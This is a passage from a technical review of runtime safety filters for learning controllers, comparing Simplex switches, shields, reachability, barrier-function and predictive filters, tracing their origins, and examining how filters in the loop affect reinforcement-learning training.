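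To test this design, they injected a fault that reversed the advanced controller's steering. In simulations based on the same equations as the safe sets, the robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in all 1,000 runs of each set-up. Having both fallbacks helped only slightly. The advanced controller kept control until the robot was, on average, 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with only one fallback.

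The results on the real robot were much worse until the researchers made the decision module look further ahead. The table adds up their results for three path curvatures, with each fallback alone and with both together.

| How far ahead the module looks | Interventions | Times the robot broke the limit | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
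| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations imply that looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead is enough, but they leave out wheel slip and motor delays. A longer look-ahead compensates for these, but the researchers chose its length by trial, so the 0.75-second result is experimental evidence, not proof. All three failures at 0.5 seconds happened with both fallbacks available, when the module switched directly to the faster one. The second fallback therefore made the real robot less safe at that setting, although the equations predicted that switching was safe.

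Jäger and colleagues then tested the system with a network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in three runs on an urban track and needed about one brief intervention per run.

### When a check is late

| Design | Established beforehand | Computed during operation | If a check or takeover is late |
|---|---|---|---|
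| SOTER | Fallback and the four conditions | Whether any commands could leave the safe set within two periods | The guarantee fails if the fallback doesn't run in time |
| Neural Simplex | Fallback and its safe set | The next state, a test for returning control, and retraining | A late safety check can endanger the plant; late retraining can't |
| Black-Box Simplex | Plan checker and a safe initial plan | A complete plan and a check of its safety | The module follows the stored plan |
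| 2025 path-tracking robot | A safe set estimated from simulations | Whether the robot is inside a fixed boundary | A buffer covers one control period |
| 2026 multi-fallback robot | Safe sets for each fallback and range of curvature | Path curvature, a combined safe set and a prediction | No stored plan, so the check has to finish on time |

The 2026 robot keeps its calculations small so that its checks finish on time. Over 81,749 decisions, a check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, out of the 50 milliseconds available. Jäger and colleagues argue that designs like Black-Box Simplex risk running out of time on small computers. But if that happens, Black-Box Simplex performs worse but remains safe as long as the module can still send the stored commands on time.

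A stored plan can't react to what the plant actually does. Suppose the car is 0.905 from the wall and moving at speed 1.3, and its plan is to brake for 13 steps and then stop braking. If the brakes are 5% weaker than modeled, the car will still be moving at 0.065 when the braking ends, and it will roll into the wall. An ordinary fallback would keep braking and stop the car 0.016 short of the wall. Mehmood and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by ending each plan in a backup set, where a proven controller can take over.

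## How do shields and safety filters differ from a switch?

A Simplex decision module can either pass the advanced controller's command or send the fallback's. If the car is accelerating slightly too hard towards the wall, the module brakes at full strength, although a slightly weaker acceleration might have been safe. Most of the newer filters have more options. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. Filters based on barrier functions or planning look for the safe command closest to the one the agent chose. Reachability filters still switch, but they calculate the largest safe set instead of the safe set for one fallback controller.

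### Shields: solving a game in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield before the agent starts learning. They begin with a safety rule written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

That rule comes from an example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second. Up to 1 litre a second flows out. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

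The shield comes from five steps.

1. A program translates the rule into a *finite-state machine*, a list of possible situations and the moves between them. For the tank, it keeps track of how recently the valve changed.
2. Engineers write an *abstraction*, a second finite-state machine that covers everything the environment might do. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as how much energy the heater uses.
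3. The program combines the two into a game. In each turn the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
4. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, which contains every state from which the agent can avoid losing forever. It can do this by starting with all the states that obey the rule and repeatedly removing those from which the environment could force the game out of the remaining set.
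5. The shield permits an action only if the action is certain to keep the game in the winning region.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again, so opening it at 93 litres could raise the level to 99. Opening it at 94 litres could raise the level to 100, which breaks the rule.

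The winning region corresponds to the safe set in Simplex, but it doesn't depend on an existing fallback controller. The algorithm considers every possible response, so the shield forbids an action only if the abstraction allows the environment to force a violation afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues call this *minimum interference*. The shield can still forbid harmless actions if the abstraction is so coarse that it includes events that never happen in reality.

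An abstraction that leaves out real events is more dangerous. The game counts any state that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, so the shield doesn't guarantee safety in those states. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still let the agent open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent. A *preemptive* shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, so the agent's software has to accept a list that changes at every step. A *post-posed* shield comes after the agent and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. This design is closer to Simplex, and it works even with an agent that has finished training and was not built to work with a shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, in which case the shield uses the highest-ranked safe one.

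Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings.

| Task | Safety rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A robot visits coloured regions in two grid worlds | Don't hit a wall or a moving opponent; in one world, don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Shielded robots stayed safe and tended to learn faster |
| A car drives around a block | Don't hit a wall | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded one was still crashing at the end |
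| A submarine collects divers in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface early without a diver | The shield prevented violations and left the agent's performance unchanged |
| A valve controls the water tank | The rules above | Both kinds of agent found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner |

The shields took two seconds or less to compute in the tests with a reported time, but the conditions were favourable. The grid-world shields had an exact model of the environment. In Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield got the submarine's depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors.

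### Reachability filters: planning for the worst disturbance

A shield works with a finite list of states and actions, so it suits a valve better than an aircraft. In 2011 Gillula and Tomlin introduced a *safety framework* for plants with continuous motion. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes the framework as computing a safe set and a matching safe policy, which can override a learning algorithm to keep the plant inside the set.

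*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) developed this further. It also treats safety as a game, in which the controller acts to keep the plant within its constraints and a disturbance, such as wind, acts to push it out. For each starting state, the *value function* *V* gives the smallest safety margin the plant would ever have if both sides played optimally. The safe set consists of the states where *V* is zero or more.

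For the car, the margin can be its distance from the wall. With no disturbance, the best the controller can do is brake at full strength, so

*V* = *d* − *v*²/2.

At distance 2 and speed 1.9, *V* is about 0.2, so the car would stop 0.2 short of the wall. If a disturbance could push the car towards the wall as hard as the slope in the earlier example, *V* would be about −0.26, and the same state would be outside the safe set.

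The filter passes the agent's command through while *V* is positive. When *V* reaches zero, it instead sends the command that raises *V* fastest against the worst disturbance. This is a switch like the one in Simplex, except that the same calculation produces both the fallback and the safe set.

If engineers set a high limit on the disturbances they allow for, the safe set is small, but a low limit might not cover the disturbances that actually occur. Fisac and colleagues therefore learn the limit from data. They use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives the uncertainty at each point. The filter assumes that the disturbance in each state lies within the 95% confidence interval.

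Recalculating *V* can take seconds or minutes, and the model may turn out to be wrong in the meantime. So the filter also compares new measurements with the model. If the measurements cast doubt on the assumed limits at the current state, the filter switches to the safe policy, even in the middle of the safe set. This check covers only the plant's immediate surroundings. Checking the limits along a whole boundary around the plant would give a stronger guarantee, but it takes too much computation for many real-time uses.

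The researchers tested the method on quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. The agent controlled only vertical flight and had to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

- **Learning from nothing.** The agent started in mid-air with every setting at zero, so the drone fell. The filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 60 seconds the agent could roughly follow a path between two heights, and the drone never crashed.
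- **Updating the model.** After 10 seconds of flight, the system calculated a new safe set that turned out to be too large. The filter noticed that the measurements didn't fit the model and kept the drone away from the floor. A further update, based on 20 seconds of data, corrected the safe set.
- **An unexpected wind.** The researchers switched on a fan near the floor. With the confidence check, the drone avoided the disturbed air. Without it, the drone hit the ground repeatedly.

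These tests are stronger evidence than a simulation, and the fan test shows why a proof about a model isn't enough. But the problem was small, since the filter needed only the drone's height and vertical speed, and a separate controller kept the drone level. Describing a quadrotor's full motion takes 12 numbers, far too many for this kind of grid.

Fisac and colleagues point out that the filter doesn't have to send the safest command when it intervenes. It could send the command closest to the agent's among those that stop *V* from falling. They chose the safest command because it increases the margin most, which helps if the model is wrong.

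### Barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

Filters based on *control barrier functions* make the opposite choice. A control barrier function *h* assigns each state a number that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

*ḣ* ≥ −α*h*.

Here *ḣ* is the rate of change of *h*, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. The limit tightens as the plant approaches the edge of the safe set, and at the edge *h* may not fall at all, so the plant stays in the set. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) proves this for two kinds of barrier function and demonstrates the method on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

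At each moment, the filter searches for the command closest to the agent's that satisfies the condition. In the equations of motion for many machines, the command's effect is proportional to its size. The search is then a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

The safety margin from the earlier sections, *h* = 2*d* − *v*², works as a barrier function for the car. If the car accelerates at *a*, the margin changes at the rate

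*ḣ* = −2*v*(1 + *a*).

Suppose the car is at distance 1 with speed 1, so that *h* is 1, and the engineer has set α to 1. The margin falls at a rate of 2(1 + *a*), and the filter limits that rate to 1, so the acceleration *a* can be at most −0.5. If the agent requests +1, the filter changes the command to −0.5 and the car brakes at half strength.

A Simplex module that checks ten times a second would still pass the command of +1. After one step of full acceleration the car would be at distance 0.895 with speed 1.1. The margin would be 0.58, so the car could still stop in time.

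The barrier filter intervenes earlier because it limits how quickly the car may use up its margin, rather than only checking that some margin remains. Engineers can adjust this limit by changing α. A larger α gives the agent more freedom but leads to later, harder braking. If α were 4, for example, the filter would allow the command of +1 in this state.

The main difficulty is finding a suitable *h*. The function 2*d* − *v*² works because it includes the stopping distance. The distance *d* alone would not work, because its rate of change is −*v*, which doesn't depend on the current acceleration, so no command could affect the filter's condition. For a more complicated machine, finding a suitable function can be as hard as finding a safe set for Simplex.

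Choosing the nearest safe command can also leave the plant stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the filter can create new equilibria away from the target, where the plant settles and stays. A robot might stop safely in front of an obstacle and never drive around it.

### Predictive filters: always keeping a plan

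A predictive safety filter searches for a plan that starts with a command close to the agent's and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger call these states the *terminal safe set*, which serves the same purpose as the backup set in the earlier section on switching. The filter therefore doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set.

1. The agent proposes a command.
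2. The filter searches for a plan of *N* commands that obeys all the constraints and ends in the terminal safe set. Among such plans, it chooses one whose first command is as close as possible to the agent's.
3. If it finds a plan, it sends the first command to the plant.
4. If it finds none, it searches again for a plan with one command fewer. With an accurate model this search always succeeds, because the rest of the previous plan is a solution.
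5. If searches for a full-length plan keep failing, the filter keeps shortening the plan. When no steps are left, the plant is in the terminal safe set and a controller designed for that set takes over.

Like a predictive filter, Black-Box Simplex relies on the rest of its last safe plan. But it accepts or rejects the agent's command, while a predictive filter can adjust it. The predictive filter also calculates the shortened plan from the plant's actual state, so it can correct small errors that a stored list of commands would not.

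To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the constraints stricter for later steps in the plan. They prove that the plant then stays safe with at least a chosen probability, provided a plan exists at the start and the model's errors are small enough. The theorem doesn't specify a limit for these errors, and they suggest finding it through simulations, so in practice part of the guarantee rests on testing.

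They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that an agent had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past vertical. The motor was weak, and the initial data covered only movements near hanging. The terminal safe set contained slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging straight down. With the chosen settings, a 20-step plan had to end within about 19 degrees of that position. After eight attempts, or 30 seconds, the agent reached upright without breaking a constraint, whereas it broke the constraints when it ran without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved.

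Three years later, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), the same researchers warned that even small departures from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. A small push may leave the plant in a state from which no plan satisfies every constraint. They added a second optimisation problem that always has a solution because it allows constraint violations but penalises them. The solution steers the plant back to states where the original filter works.

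### Three parts in common

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brings these methods into one framework, with the same three parts as the definition of a safety filter in the first section. In the notation of *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), these are the fallback policy π; the safety monitor Δ, which scores a proposed command *u* in state *x*; and the intervention scheme φ.

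With a score of zero or more meaning safe, a Simplex switch has the intervention scheme

φ(*x*, *u*) = *u* if Δ(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0, and π(*x*) otherwise.

The other filters make different choices.

| Filter | Fallback policy | What the monitor checks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified controller | Whether that controller could recover from the next state | Replace the command |
| Shield | A winning strategy in the game | Whether the action keeps the game in the winning region | Offer only safe actions, or replace an unsafe one |
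| Reachability filter | The command that raises *V* fastest | Whether *V* is positive | Replace the command |
| Barrier filter | Any policy that satisfies the barrier condition | How fast *h* would fall | Send the nearest permitted command |
| Predictive filter | The rest of the last plan, then a terminal controller | Whether a safe plan exists | Send the first command of the closest plan |

The framework includes a theorem that generalizes the central claim for Simplex. If the monitor is valid, the filter keeps the plant safe under any agent, from any starting state that the monitor approves. Researchers can apply the theorem to each new design without proving it again. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), for example, applies it to a filter that combines a temporal-logic rule, as in a shield, with a value function, as in a reachability filter.

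Hsu and colleagues also define a *perfect* filter, which changes a command only if the command could take the plant out of the largest possible safe set. Such a filter never rules out the best safe policy, because it passes all of that policy's commands unchanged. Finding some safe set is usually easy, since a robot in an unchanging room is safe if it never moves, but finding one large enough to be useful is hard.

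### Which filter leaves the agent most freedom?

The table shows what three filters do to the car when it starts at distance 1 with speed 1 and the agent always requests +1. The Simplex switch is latched, and the predictive filter's plans must end with the car no longer moving towards the wall. Both act ten times a second. The barrier filter acts continuously, with α set to 1.

| Time | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
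|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | +1 | −0.50 | +1 |
| 0.1 s | +1 | −0.52 | +1 |
| 0.2 s | −1 | −0.54 | about −0.5 |
| 0.3 s | −1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Final distance | 0.06 | Approaches zero but never reaches it | Almost zero |

**Smoothness.** The barrier filter brakes most gently, never exceeding about 60% of full strength, while the other two go from full acceleration to full braking within two steps. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a small change in the state can cause only a proportionally small change in the command. A switch can't guarantee this, and the quadrotor's filter chattered near the edge of its safe set. Smoothness matters even more when the filter corrects a person's actions. *Safety with Agency* (2025) uses barrier functions to filter the actions of human racing drivers, changing them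 as little as possible.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) measures freedom by the set of states in which a filter leaves the agent's command unchanged. For a car at speed 1 whose agent commands full acceleration, the Simplex switch leaves the command unchanged at any distance above about 0.71, as does the predictive filter if its plans are long enough for the car to stop. The barrier filter starts changing the command at distance 2.5. Its changes are smaller but occur in many more states, so "minimally invasive" can mean either changing commands slightly or changing them in few states.

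Small changes can also use up the safety margin. At 0.2 seconds, the predictive filter brakes at half strength because that is just enough to avoid the wall, and the car ends up almost touching it. The Simplex switch brakes fully and keeps a gap of 0.06. If the brakes were slightly weaker than modeled, the predictive filter's car would crash first.

**Computation.** Shields and reachability filters do most of their computation in advance and then look up the answer, but that computation grows very quickly with the number of variables. Predictive filters don't need a map of the safe set, but they must solve a planning problem at every step. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* identifies the same trade-off between methods that compute safe sets and methods that plan during operation. A barrier filter needs little computation once someone has found *h*. *Applied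 Safety Critical Control* shows how to avoid finding a formula for *h* by having the filter simulate a backup controller for a limited time and use the result. The filter then depends on a good backup controller, as Simplex does.

A shield needs the least detailed model, but that abstraction must include everything the environment can do. The other filters need equations of motion and some limit on the error in those equations. The reachability and predictive filters described here can improve their models from data. Barrier and predictive filters also need a fallback for when the optimiser finds no solution in time, which *Physical AI* lists among the requirements for a working filter. A simple verified controller of the kind used in Simplex could serve as that fallback.

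## Did safety filters for learning agents descend from Simplex?

Some safety filters for learning agents descended from Simplex, but the papers that introduced the best-known filters point to other origins. There is good evidence that the filters share Simplex's structure, and that researchers later applied the vocabulary of Simplex and runtime assurance, along with the related arguments about certification, to filters that already existed. The evidence that inventors took ideas from Simplex covers only a smaller group of systems, several of which have "Simplex" in their names.

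### What the founding papers cite

Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small circuit to a chip design too complex to verify. The circuit corrects the design's output only when that output would break a critical rule. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem and Könighofer, applied shields to reinforcement learning, and Fisac and colleagues published their reachability filter.

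| Paper | References | Cites Simplex or runtime assurance? | Main sources it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | 20 | No | Runtime enforcement; methods for generating robust systems from specifications |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | 24 | No | The 2015 shield; reinforcement learning with a human teacher |
| Fisac and colleagues, 2017 | 41 | No | Differential games; earlier work by Gillula and Tomlin |

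The researchers may have known about Simplex even though they didn't cite it. They could have picked up the idea at a conference, or known about the design and thought it irrelevant. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which was developing runtime assurance for aircraft, partly funded two of the researchers who adapted shields to learning agents, but this shows only that they could have learned of the idea that way.

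The 2015 paper's discussion of earlier work is better evidence. Bloem and colleagues compare shields with *runtime enforcement*, in which a monitor stops a program from breaking a rule. Schneider's 2000 version halts the program when it violates the rule. Ligatti and colleagues suppress or insert actions, and Falcone and colleagues hold actions back until they are known to be safe. None of these methods suits a chip, which has to produce an output at every time step and can't stop or wait. Simplex meets that requirement because it immediately sends a different command. If Bloem and colleagues had been working from Simplex, it would have been the obvious design to discuss.

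Their main example, a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road, also belongs to a different tradition. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches and for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The researchers planted a bug that occasionally skipped the all-red step, and the shield restored it. Ammann had used traffic lights to explain safety kernels 21 years earlier. Neither system has to predict a machine's motion, the problem that shaped Simplex.

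The 2015 shield also had its own rule for returning control, which lets it override the design for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If the design commits another violation during those steps, the shield stops keeping its output close to the design's and only enforces the rules. Three years later, SOTER returned control by a different method.

The game-solving method used for shields comes from research on building systems automatically from logical specifications. Bloem and colleagues trace this research to a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in the early 1960s, about thirty years before Simplex.

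### Older roots in control theory

Reachability filters come from the theory of *differential games*, in which two opponents continuously influence a moving system. The 2017 paper cites mathematical work on these games from 1984. Gillula and Tomlin applied reachability to learning. Gillula's Stanford thesis, *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, describes wrapping the output of a reinforcement learning algorithm in a second controller that protects the system against the worst disturbance. He tried this on a simulated pendulum and on a real quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online* (2012), Gillula and Tomlin had a quadrotor learn to control its altitude, and the learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one.

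Fisac and colleagues were also responding to the ways other researchers had kept learning robots safe. In one project, a trained pilot could take over a learning helicopter by remote control. Other teams tested a car on an empty track and flew a quadrotor inside a net. Fisac and colleagues wanted a method with provable guarantees that would work outside such special conditions. A human pilot who takes over from an unverified controller plays the same role as a Simplex fallback, so Fisac's group could have reached a similar design by automating a practice already used in their own field.

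Reinforcement learning had its own early form of switching. In 2003 Perkins and Barto let an agent choose among several controllers that engineers had designed in advance using Lyapunov functions. The design resembles Simplex, except that every controller was already safe, so the agent could do the switching itself. Fisac and colleagues count the method among the earliest proposals for safe learning, but object that it restricts the agent too much.

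Barrier functions have another history. Hobbs and colleagues give the underlying result, *Nagumo's theorem*. Suppose a function *h* marks out a set of states in the way a barrier function does. Under suitable mathematical conditions, the plant stays in the set if and only if

*ḣ* ≥ 0 wherever *h* = 0.

Nagumo's condition requires that *h* not be falling at the edge of the safe set. For the car and the wall, only full braking satisfies it there. The barrier condition in the previous section, *ḣ* ≥ −α*h*, reduces to Nagumo's at the edge, where *h* = 0, and also limits *ḣ* everywhere else.

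In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie used barrier certificates to verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the field, cites this work. A barrier certificate checks a system whose controller already exists, whereas a control barrier function helps engineers choose the commands. Xu and colleagues compare the move from certificates to control barrier functions with Sontag's extension of Lyapunov functions, which turned a test for stability into a way to design stable controllers.

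Simplex and barrier filters have a common ancestor, the Lyapunov function. Seto and Sha used one to calculate the pendulum's ellipsoid in 1999, and the researchers who developed barrier functions modelled them on Lyapunov functions. The two methods would therefore look alike even if neither group had read the other's work.

Predictive filters grew out of *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Hobbs and colleagues point out that model predictive control research also uses terminal sets. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), by Wabersich and Zeilinger, draws heavily on that research and also cites work on control barrier functions.

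These three kinds of filter influenced one another. Zeilinger worked at Berkeley from 2012 to 2014 and co-wrote the 2017 reachability paper, a year before the predictive filter appeared. In 2023 she and Wabersich wrote a survey of all three methods with Tomlin, Ames and others. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) cites that survey. So there is more direct evidence that the filters influenced one another than that Simplex influenced them.

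### How much does the resemblance prove?

The best argument that Simplex had a wider influence is that it came first and later safety filters closely resemble it. By 2001, Sha had explicitly allowed for neural networks as advanced controllers, long before shields or predictive filters existed.

But much of the similarity follows from the guarantee itself. If a guard keeps a plant safe whatever its controller requests, the set of states the guarded plant can reach must contain none that break a safety rule. In each of these states, the guard must also have a command that keeps the plant within the set, in case the controller's command would not. Control theorists call such a set *control invariant*. Anyone who wants this guarantee therefore needs a safe set, a way to check commands against it, and a safe command to send instead.

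Alshiekh and colleagues arrived at the same reasoning from game theory and illustrated it with a car heading for a cliff. Hobbs and colleagues later explained runtime assurance with a car and a wall, which is almost the same example because the physical problem is the same.

Shared features are better evidence of borrowing when the safety guarantee doesn't require them. The most distinctive feature of this kind in Simplex is its separately written and verified fallback controller. Shields, reachability filters and barrier filters don't need one, which fits the origins given in their founding papers.

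### Filters that do descend from Simplex

Neural Simplex is the clearest case of a safety filter descended from Simplex. Phan and colleagues write that it is "inspired by the Simplex control architecture of Sha et al." They keep the verified fallback, the decision module and the rule for switching away from an unsafe command. They add retraining and reverse switching, which they present as solutions to limitations of Simplex.

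SOTER, Black-Box Simplex and the path-tracking robots at Freiberg also belong to this line, since they all reuse the decision module and the fallback. Air Force researchers who study learning agents work in the same tradition. The tutorial by Hobbs, who works for the Air Force, has a section on Simplex and covers filters that guard agents during training.

By 2019, people working on Simplex knew about shields. Phan and colleagues discuss shields as an alternative way to train an agent safely, and their pendulum experiment compares Neural Simplex's penalties with training on replacement commands. They use the term "preemptive shield" for one that replaces unsafe actions, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues use it for one that offers a list of safe actions in advance. The comparison can't show that Simplex had influenced the invention of shields four years earlier.

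### One family, named afterwards

The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, first released in 2021, did much to group these designs under the name "runtime assurance". It describes a shield as a runtime assurance mechanism that operates during training. It treats Simplex as one category of runtime assurance and *active set invariance filters*, which include barrier filters, as another. This classification groups shields with Simplex without implying that either descended from the other. The tutorial attributes the field to research in control theory, computer science and several branches of engineering.

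Hobbs and colleagues include walking robots, road vehicles and air traffic control in their list of applications, but acknowledge that these systems are "not always directly associated with the term *run time assurance*". They classify the systems by function, which helps engineers compare designs but does little to show where each design came from.

The new classification soon reached researchers who work on barrier functions. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the tutorial alongside the earlier barrier papers. Barrier filters had also influenced runtime assurance before they were classified as part of it. Hobbs and colleagues give the arrival of these filters, which make small, smooth corrections, as one reason runtime assurance became popular.

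Arguments about certification are harder to use as evidence of descent from Simplex, because they also appeared independently. Bloem and colleagues suggested in 2015 that engineers could certify a shield, or the program that generates it, instead of the complex design it monitors. They wanted shields to work with third-party components whose source code was unavailable, and to remain valid when the design changed. The Simplex designers had similar concerns about commercial parts and upgrades twenty years earlier. Later researchers mainly took from aerospace the connection to particular approval processes, such as certifying that an aircraft is fit to fly.

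Recent papers often present all these designs together. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, call Simplex "one canonical lineage" of systems that check an unverified controller. They describe barrier filters as "close analogues", which doesn't imply descent from Simplex, and say the pattern "appears as shielding" in reinforcement learning. They also credit Simplex with first combining an unverified controller, a certified fallback and a switch, but the proposal in Melliar-Smith's 1983 report had already combined much the same parts.

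Their main result shows why the shared structure matters even without a shared history. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time, and a planner keeps proposing new commands until one passes. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals passes is about 40%. Wan and colleagues prove that the monitor can avoid this problem by certifying a set of commands at once. The chance of executing an unsafe proposal is then no greater than the chance that the set contains any unsafe command, however the planner chooses. A barrier filter already defines such a set if it has an accurate model and knows the full state. Analyses of Simplex usually involve only one proposed command at each step, so the problem doesn't arise there.

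Zheng and colleagues combine the vocabularies even more closely. Their plan for guarding systems that contain large AI models has a runtime assurance layer with a Simplex architecture, and shielding is one mechanism in that layer. A reader who first saw shields there could easily assume they began as part of Simplex.

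## What happens to learning when a filter is in the loop?

A Simplex guard can repeatedly override an ordinary program without changing it, but a reinforcement learning agent learns from whatever follows its actions, including overrides. It may learn to avoid them, learn nothing from them, or come to rely on them. Neural Simplex used this effect deliberately by retraining a network on rejected commands, but a filter can also affect learning without its designers intending it.

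Designers have to decide whether the filter operates during training, after training or both. They also have to decide whether the agent records the action it proposed or the one the plant executed, and whether an intervention reduces the agent's reward.

### Crediting the wrong action

Suppose a car is so close to a wall that it must brake now. Its agent can propose braking, which earns a reward of 1, or accelerating, which would cause a crash and earn a reward of −100. A filter replaces acceleration with braking. The table shows what a simple agent would learn if it kept an average reward for each action.

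| Training set-up | Average for accelerating | Average for braking | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −100 | 1 | Braking |
| Filter; agent records its proposal | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Filter; agent records the executed action | No data | 1 | Depends on its initial guess |
| Filter; agent records its proposal and pays 1 per intervention | 0 | 1 | Braking |

Recording the proposal gives the agent accurate information about the car *with* its filter, since proposing acceleration leads to a reward of 1. The information becomes wrong when someone removes the filter. An agent that chose between the two actions at random would then crash half the time.

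Recording the executed action gives accurate information about the car itself, but none about accelerating. If the agent initially guessed that accelerating was worth 5, it would keep proposing to accelerate, because no experience would correct the guess.

Recording the executed action causes another problem for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions chosen in other ways. Suppose braking earns −1 because it wastes time, and a simple on-policy algorithm makes an action less likely after a negative reward. If the agent records its proposals, both braking and acceleration are followed by −1, and the changes to their probabilities cancel out on average. If it records executed actions, every record shows braking followed by −1. The algorithm keeps making braking less likely, so the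 agent proposes acceleration increasingly often.

### When many proposals become one action

Filters that send the nearest safe command also hide information from the agent. In the earlier barrier filter example, the car could accelerate at no more than −0.5. Proposals of −0.4 and +1 both become −0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that −0.4 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares two ways of including such a filter in training.

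Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the learning algorithm stays the same, and the agent has to learn the filter's effects from experience. In the second, the algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed command would alter the executed one. But if the filter sends the car −0.5 whether the agent proposes +1 or +0.9, the calculated effect is zero, and the algorithm gets no indication of which way to adjust the proposal.

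Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction helps, because a proposal of +1 is then penalized 15 times as heavily as one of −0.4. With remedies like this, the version with the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the other in a range of environments.

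### An experiment with 880 agents

The most detailed evidence on these choices comes from Hamilton, Dunlap, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An *ablation study* removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The group had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning and found unfair comparisons. For example, some researchers had given the safe agents easier starting points or tuned only the safe method's settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when the group corrected for this.

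The study covered 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, and the other was to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres, so an agent could obey it and still arrive too fast.

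Half the setups used PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, and half used SAC, an off-policy one. For docking, the filter was either a Simplex switch or a barrier filter, with an explicit or implicit safe set. The group tested every finished agent with the filter on and with it off. The table shows the results for PPO agents that trained under a filter in the two-dimensional task and recorded their proposed actions.

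| Filter | Penalty for interventions? | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Speed violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, explicit | No | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Switch, explicit | Yes | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switch, implicit | No | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Switch, implicit | Yes | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Barrier, explicit | No | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Barrier, explicit | Yes | 93% | 80% | 153 |
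| Barrier, implicit | No | 96% | 19% | 115 |
| Barrier, implicit | Yes | 95% | 77% | 156 |

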